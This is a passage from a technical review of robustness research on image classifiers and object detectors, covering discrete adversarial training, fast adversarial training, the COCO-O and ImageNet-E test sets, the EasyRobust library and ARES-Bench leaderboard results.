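| DAT, α = 0.4 (13% of words changed) | 74.28 | 36.20 | 77.25 | 38.75 | 24.31 |

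DAT raises FGSM accuracy by 18.47 points. Rebuilding the images contributes 11.75 of those points, replacing words at random adds 5.07, and choosing the replacements adversarially adds the last 1.65, about 9 percent of the total. The adversarial choice also accounts for only 0.05 points of the 0.39-point gain in clean accuracy, but for about a third of the gain on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Mao and colleagues correctly conclude that adversarial replacement is better than random replacement, but most of the gain on these tests comes from rebuilding the images and replacing words at random.

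With a stronger attack (α = 0.4), the usual trade-off returns. The model is more robust to FGSM, but its clean accuracy and mCE are worse than with ordinary training. ViT-B/16 loses little at the larger α. The random-replacement test covers only ResNet-50, so the larger gains on ViT-B/16 may depend more on the adversary.

Mao and colleagues attribute DAT's success to how closely its training images resemble clean ones. They compared the averages and variances in ResNet-50's last batch normalization layer, which rescales features using statistics from each batch of images. DAT images produced statistics closer to those of clean images than ordinary adversarial images did, so DAT should distort these statistics less during training. This can't be the whole explanation, because vision transformers don't use batch normalization, yet ViT-B/16 gained more than ResNet-50.

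Clean accuracy also depends on how well the images are rebuilt. With a VQGAN that uses one visual word per 16 by 16 block, ResNet-50 reaches 75.65 percent, below the 76.13 percent it reaches without DAT. The image tokenizer from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, blurs the pictures and gives 75.23 percent. Cutting the vocabulary from 16,384 words to 256 still gives 76.52 percent, which is above the result without DAT.

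This complicates the paper's statement that ViT-Huge reached its mCE of 31.40 "without extra data". The classifier was trained without extra labelled images, but the VQGAN that rebuilt its training pictures was trained on OpenImages, a separate collection. With the only VQGAN trained on ImageNet alone, ResNet-50 reaches 75.88 percent, again below the baseline. The more likely cause is that VQGAN's coarser 16 by 16 blocks, not its training data, because it gives slightly better results than the equally coarse one trained on OpenImages. Still, the paper has no example of DAT raising clean accuracy with ImageNet images alone.

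### What others have done with DAT

Zhou, Wang and colleagues propose the most direct successor, discrete adversarial distillation, in the paper that includes the AutoAttack test. Their large "teacher" is OpenAI's CLIP model, which was trained on images paired with text. They create adversarial examples against CLIP instead of the model being trained, rebuild them with VQGAN, and keep those that CLIP still classifies correctly. A smaller "student" is then trained to match CLIP's outputs on both the original and the altered images. Because CLIP doesn't change, the researchers can reuse its adversarial examples, so training takes twice as much computation as normal instead of 3.5 times as much.

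With ViT-B/16 as the student, the successor reaches 65.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet-R, against 47.3 for DAT, and 46.1 percent on ImageNet-Sketch, against 34.8. DAT is still more accurate on clean images, at 81.5 percent against 79.6, and has a lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, at 44.7 against 53.2. Much of the successor's advantage comes from training the student on CLIP's outputs. When the student trains on the altered images without those outputs, its ImageNet-R accuracy falls to 51.7 percent and its average over seven tests is below DAT's.

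Adversarial changes seem to matter more here than in DAT. When VQGAN rebuilds the images without them, the student's accuracy on ImageNet-R is 49.3 percent instead of 65.1. But Zhou, Wang and colleagues didn't try random word replacement, which produced most of the effect in Mao and colleagues' experiment.

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) uses discrete codes as a defence, rebuilding radio signals before classifying them. Accuracy stays above 95 percent under FGSM and PGD for small to medium perturbations. With a continuous code, it drops to 84 percent under FGSM and 54 percent under PGD at a budget of 0.1. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) examines how to protect the step that turns an image into visual words. Adversarially training a tokenizer and classifier together gave the best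 results on the training task but badly damaged clean performance on other tasks. Training only the encoder, without labels, improved robustness across tasks. DAT leaves its VQGAN fixed and unprotected, which is safe only because the finished classifier doesn't use it.

DAT's mCE of 31.40 was the best reported on ImageNet-C when its paper came out in 2022, but it has probably been beaten since. Most of that result came from the large pretrained model, which had an mCE of 33.92 before DAT. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still describes ImageNet-C as a standard benchmark and notes that fine-tuning models pretrained on large datasets can make them substantially more robust. Newer mCE figures aren't always comparable with DAT's. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses 49 corruption types and a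 different reference model, so its best score of 62.9 on one question set can't be used to rank DAT.

### Two costs of ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training remains the better method for resisting strong attacks, but the Alibaba group has studied two of its drawbacks. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, found that adversarially trained models base their predictions on very few features of the image, and increasingly so as the training budget grows. (The l∞ in the title refers to a limit on the largest change to any pixel.) They measured this with the Gini coefficient, commonly used for income inequality, which is 0 if every pixel has equal influence on the prediction and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it. They also showed that adding noise to the most influential pixels,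 or covering them, easily fools such models.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, repeated the finding independently. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the Gini coefficient of a ResNet-18 was 0.544 after ordinary training and 0.933 after adversarial training. Noise on the most influential pixels made the adversarially trained model wrong about 70 percent of the time. They cut that error rate to about 10 percent by training the model to distribute influence over the pixels as an ordinary model does, which lowered accuracy under adversarial attack by one or two points. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, however, the adversarially trained model withstood both noise and covering better than the ordinary one.

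The other drawback is the computation needed. Training with one-step FGSM examples is much cheaper, but it often fails through catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robust accuracy during training. This happens when the loss becomes so strongly curved around the image that a single step misses the worst perturbations, and the model trains on examples that are too weak. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, compared more than ten fast methods and combined what worked into a new one, FGSM-LAW. (The paper lists Chen, Mao, Duan and Xue under Alibaba's Security Department, which links Duan to the division directly.)

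FGSM-LAW starts each attack from a random point and blanks out part of each training image. It also penalizes large changes in the model's output and internal features relative to the size of the perturbation, which keeps the loss closer to linear. The final model's parameters are an average over training that excludes moments when the adversarial examples were too weak. The penalty contributes most, raising accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 42.37 to 48.05 percent. The other two additions bring it to 49.22 percent. The table compares FGSM-LAW with ordinary PGD training and with FGSM-RS, a simpler fast method. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, and 4/255 on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50.

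| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Minutes | ImageNet clean | ImageNet AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.65 | 48.93 | 265 | 64.02 | 34.96 | 211.2 |
| FGSM-RS | 83.82 | 0.00 | 51 | 55.62 | 26.24 | 44.5 |
| FGSM-LAW | 81.36 | 49.22 | 81 | 66.14 | 30.12 | 62.3 |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM-LAW matches PGD training in less than a third of the time. On ImageNet, it saves even more time, and Jia and colleagues call its robustness "comparable", although it is almost five points less accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy there is 66.14 percent, two points higher than PGD training's but about ten points lower than that of a normally trained ResNet-50.

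Researchers have continued to look for the cause of catastrophic overfitting. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trace it to an imbalance between the attacker's and defender's halves of the training problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the model's parameters.

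## What do the group's test sets and code show, and who uses them?

Members of the group built two test sets that differ from most of those described so far, which are for classifiers and change the whole image. COCO-O tests object detectors, and ImageNet-E tests classifiers on photographs in which a single attribute, such as the background, has changed. The group distributes both through the repository of its code library, EasyRobust.

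### COCO-O: detecting objects in unfamiliar styles

COCO is the standard collection of photographs for training and testing object detectors, with 80 categories of everyday objects. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 6,782 web images of the same categories in six styles: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They searched for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" to get scenes with several objects, and the set has 26,624 labelled objects.

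An older test set, COCO-C, adds artificial corruptions to COCO's own photographs. COCO-O differs more from COCO, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them. The FID from COCO is 132 for COCO-O and 41 for COCO-C.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, has a mean average precision (mAP) of 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. Detectors that do better on COCO usually do better on COCO-O too, so the second score partly reflects general skill. To remove that part, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors and defined

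effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

A detector's effective robustness is its COCO-O score minus its expected score, which is 45 percent of its ordinary score. For Faster R-CNN, this is 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4. For DETR, a detector built around a transformer, it is 17.1 − 0.45 × 42.0, or −1.8. DETR has the higher COCO-O score but falls further below its expected score.

A typical detector has a backbone that extracts features from the image, a neck that combines features of different scales, and a head that locates and labels the objects. Mao and colleagues changed these parts one at a time.

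| Version of Faster R-CNN | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 |
| Swin-T backbone | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.94 |
| PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.33 |
| NAS-FPN neck | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.00 |
| Double head, the best of four alternatives | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.62 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.20 |

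The backbone matters most. The NAS-FPN neck improves the COCO score but makes the detector worse on unfamiliar images. PVTv2 beats Swin-T, although the original PVT did badly under attack in the RVT paper. PVTv2 has convolutional feed-forward networks, the component that helped most in the RVT experiments, but it also differs from PVT in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that these networks are the reason for its lead.

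Repainting the training images in other styles raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 but lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. Training for longer did not consistently improve effective robustness, which suggests that some of the progress on COCO is overfitting to that test.

The poor result for detection transformers surprised the researchers, since transformers often handle distribution shift well in classification. DETR and its successor Deformable DETR, which scored −1.5, both used ResNet-50 backbones here, so the weakness lies in how they locate objects, not how they extract features. Mao and colleagues suspect that the rules DETR learns for finding objects depend too much on the training data, but they leave the cause open. However, DETA, a later detector of the same family with a large Swin backbone and extra training data, came second among 53 strong detectors on COCO-O.

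EVA, a very large pretrained model, led in 2023 with 57.8 on COCO-O and 64.2 on COCO. GLIP-L, pretrained on images paired with text, ranked 25th on COCO, at 51.4, but third on COCO-O, at 48.0. The best detector trained without extra data, ViTDet-H, scored about 34 on COCO-O.

The researchers caution that the large models may have seen similar images in training. This is a serious problem for a test made of web images, because large training sets usually come from the web too. A model may score high because it is already familiar with sketches and cartoons. EVA's effective robustness of 28.9 is also less reliable because it depends on extending a line fitted to older, much less accurate detectors.

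Adversarial training didn't help the detector SSD on COCO-O. RobustDet, an adversarially trained version, scores 13.7, against 18.7 for plain SSD. But RobustDet also scores lower on COCO, at 31.0 against 42.0, and the two have almost the same effective robustness, at −0.28 and −0.18. Its lower COCO-O score therefore reflects weaker detection overall rather than a particular sensitivity to changes of style. The comparison is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere lists SSD at 29.5 on COCO and 13.6 on COCO-O, so the two SSD entries must differ in the model or the scoring.

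### ImageNet-E: changing one attribute at a time

A sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture and background all at once, so when a model misclassifies a sketch, it is unclear which difference caused the error. For *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore edited ordinary ImageNet photographs, changing the background or the object's size, position or direction.

They used a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. To change a background, they add noise to the photograph and let the model remove it over 50 steps. At each step they push the background towards more or less visual complexity, then put the original object back:

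xₜ₋₁ = M ⊙ xᵒ + (1 − M) ⊙ xᵇ

Here M is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, xᵒ is the original photograph with that step's level of noise added, and xᵇ is the new background. The researchers measure complexity as the total strength of the image's frequency components, which is greater for busy textures than for smooth surfaces. To change the object's size, position or direction, they cut it out, fill the hole, place the altered object on the background, and blend the two over 25 steps.

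The set contains 11 versions of each of 4,352 animal photographs, for a total of 47,872 images. Li and colleagues used only animals partly because the diffusion model drew people badly. One of the 11 versions is a control, in which the model adds and removes noise without being guided to change the background in any particular way.

The table shows percent accuracy on the original photographs and the percentage points lost after editing. The last column averages the ten edits other than the control.

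| Model | Original accuracy | Control | Simpler background | More complex background | Object shrunk to 5% of image | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 21.26 | 15.72 |
| ViT-B | 95.38 | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 14.51 | 11.05 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.42 | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 9.47 | 7.26 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 81.96 | 0.66 | 4.75 | 13.62 | 25.51 | 18.99 |
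| ResNet-50, stylized images | 91.57 | 2.23 | 7.61 | 12.19 | 24.23 | 16.98 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 93.50 | 0.98 | 6.26 | 8.38 | 21.42 | 14.70 |
| ResNet-50, debiased training | 93.34 | 1.43 | 6.09 | 11.45 | 19.27 | 14.22 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94.55 | 1.05 | 5.65 | 7.38 | 17.46 | 11.82 |

Li and colleagues report an average loss of 9.23 points for more complex backgrounds. The 14 ordinary models in their main table lose slightly less on average, 8.5 points. Shrinking the object causes a much larger loss, but it also removes information. An animal that fills 5 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image covers about as many pixels as a 50 by 50 square.

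Methods meant to make models robust had mixed results. Adversarial training and training on stylized images made ResNet-50 more sensitive to the edits than ordinary training did. Debiased training and AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, helped a little. The newer training recipe, which uses many standard augmentations and isn't specifically designed for robustness, helped most.

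Adversarial training failed most clearly on strongly textured backgrounds. When the researchers put the animals in front of leopard skin, the adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81.96 to 25.05 percent, while the ordinary ResNet-50's fell from 92.69 to 57.17 percent. With another patterned background, the network trained on stylized images labelled a goldfish as a dishwasher.

Because ResNet-50 had proved sensitive to backgrounds in the tests, Li and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of some of its training images. Only 8,781 training images had the necessary masks, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet still rose from 77.48 to 79.00 percent and the mCE improved from 68.6 to 65.8.

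### Could editing artefacts explain the losses?

A diffusion model may leave faint traces that a person overlooks but that disturb a classifier. The control partly addresses this concern. It lowers accuracy by an average of 1.3 points across the 14 ordinary models, about 15 percent of the drop with complex backgrounds. For CLIP, used without further training, it lowers accuracy by 4.88 points, nearly a third of the 15.28-point drop with complex backgrounds.

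The control can't detect artefacts that arise from pushing the background towards a target. Simplifying the background lowered the 14 models' accuracy by 5.9 points on average, although Li and colleagues had expected it to make objects easier to recognise. Complexity itself may therefore account for only two or three points of the 8.5-point drop. The rest could come from artefacts or from the loss of helpful surroundings, such as the branches around a bird.

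The evidence that artefacts matter little is better for changes of size. Enlarging the object as far as the frame allows involves the same cutting and blending, yet it lowers the ordinary models' scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. This isn't a perfect control, because larger objects hide more of the repaired background.

The researchers also compared the edited photographs with ordinary ones. ImageNet-E with randomly exchanged backgrounds has an FID of 15.57 from ImageNet, compared with 34.99 for ImageNet-9, an earlier set made by cutting and pasting. Recomputing a network's normalization statistics on the test images usually helps when those images differ in kind from the training data, but here it made almost no difference. ResNet-50 went from 79.34 to 79.33 percent on complex backgrounds. Both results make large artefacts unlikely, but neither can rule out small ones that a particular classifier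 is sensitive to.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

CLIP's results show that ImageNet-E measures something different from the older shift tests. Training CLIP further on ImageNet raises its ordinary accuracy from 68.3 to 81.2 percent and its ImageNet-E accuracy from 62.1 to 77.2 percent, but lowers its ImageNet-A accuracy from 50.1 to 35.3 percent.

The group's *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2024) tries to prevent such losses. Ordinary fine-tuning damages CLIP's ability to match an image with phrases that describe its context, such as "a sketch of". The method penalizes the model when its matches drift from the original CLIP's, which improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

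### EasyRobust

EasyRobust offers 27 methods and a collection of trained models. It uses the same standard training settings for all methods, which makes their results easier to compare. It can also spread training over many processors, which adversarial training on ImageNet requires.

The library also reports the group's own results from retraining models with its two best-known methods. The retrained RVT-S* has an mCE of 48.22, slightly better than the 49.42 in the original paper. The retrained ViT-B/16 with DAT has an mCE of 45.59, close to the original 44.65, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A is 24.61 percent instead of 30.15. The baseline in the original paper scored 19.03 percent, so the gain on ImageNet-A is about half as large, while about nine tenths of the improvement in mCE remains. Different training settings may explain the discrepancy, but it shows that someone using the code can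 get a result far from the published one.

Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, EasyRobust's adversarially trained Swin-B scores 47.42 percent and its ResNet-50 scores 34.9 percent. Both are useful starting points, but the Swin-B result is no longer strong. The 2025 EasyRobust paper describes version 0.2.0, which dates from 2022, and the last recorded code update was in June 2024.

### ARES-Bench and the public leaderboard

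Stronger models came from ARES-Bench, a joint project of Chen, He and Xue with researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models against attacks and distribution shifts. They plotted accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets because the ranking of models can change with the budget. A ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 is less accurate than one trained at 4/255 under attacks of size 4/255, but more accurate under attacks of size 8/255.

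Liu and colleagues' main finding is a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift. Adversarial training lowers Swin-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 35.8 to 13.1 percent but raises its accuracy on sketches from 32.4 to 39.3 percent. They conclude that such training makes models rely more on shape, which helps with drawings but not with most other shifts. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K helps much more under distribution shift, raising ViT-L's average accuracy over ten ordinary and shifted test sets from 35.4 to 57.4 percent.

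Architecture mattered less under attack than earlier disputes suggested. After adversarial training, the best transformer, Swin-L, scored 62.3 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the best convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, scored 60.1. Training details made a larger difference. Augmentation, softened labels and averaged parameters raised a Swin-S's score from 48.7 percent to 55.6. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, contributed 5.2 points. EasyRobust's larger Swin-B scores about the same as the Swin-S trained without these techniques, so its training recipe may be limiting its score.

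RobustBench, an outside leaderboard, ranked the ARES-Bench Swin-L second on ImageNet in May 2026, according to its model table on PyPI, a repository for Python software. The model had 59.56 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the leader, a Swin-L trained with a method called MIMIR, had 59.68 percent. The difference is six of the leaderboard's 5,000 test images. Three other ARES-Bench models were in the top 11, and no EasyRobust model was on the list.

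All four ARES-Bench models score one to three points lower there than in their own paper, which used only 1,000 test images. With that many images, the margin of error for Swin-L is about plus or minus three points, so the difference is unsurprising.

The leaderboard also includes entries that outside developers probably built from these models. Two of the top six entries, a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L, use MeanSparse, a method that modifies networks after training. Their clean accuracies are within about 0.1 points of those of the corresponding ARES-Bench models, which suggests that MeanSparse's developers started from the ARES-Bench versions. In the table on PyPI, the modified versions score slightly lower under attack than the originals.

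Other researchers have since worked at larger scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites good results with large models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as a sign that adversarial training benefits from bigger networks. It also cites gains on CIFAR-10 from 50 million additional images.
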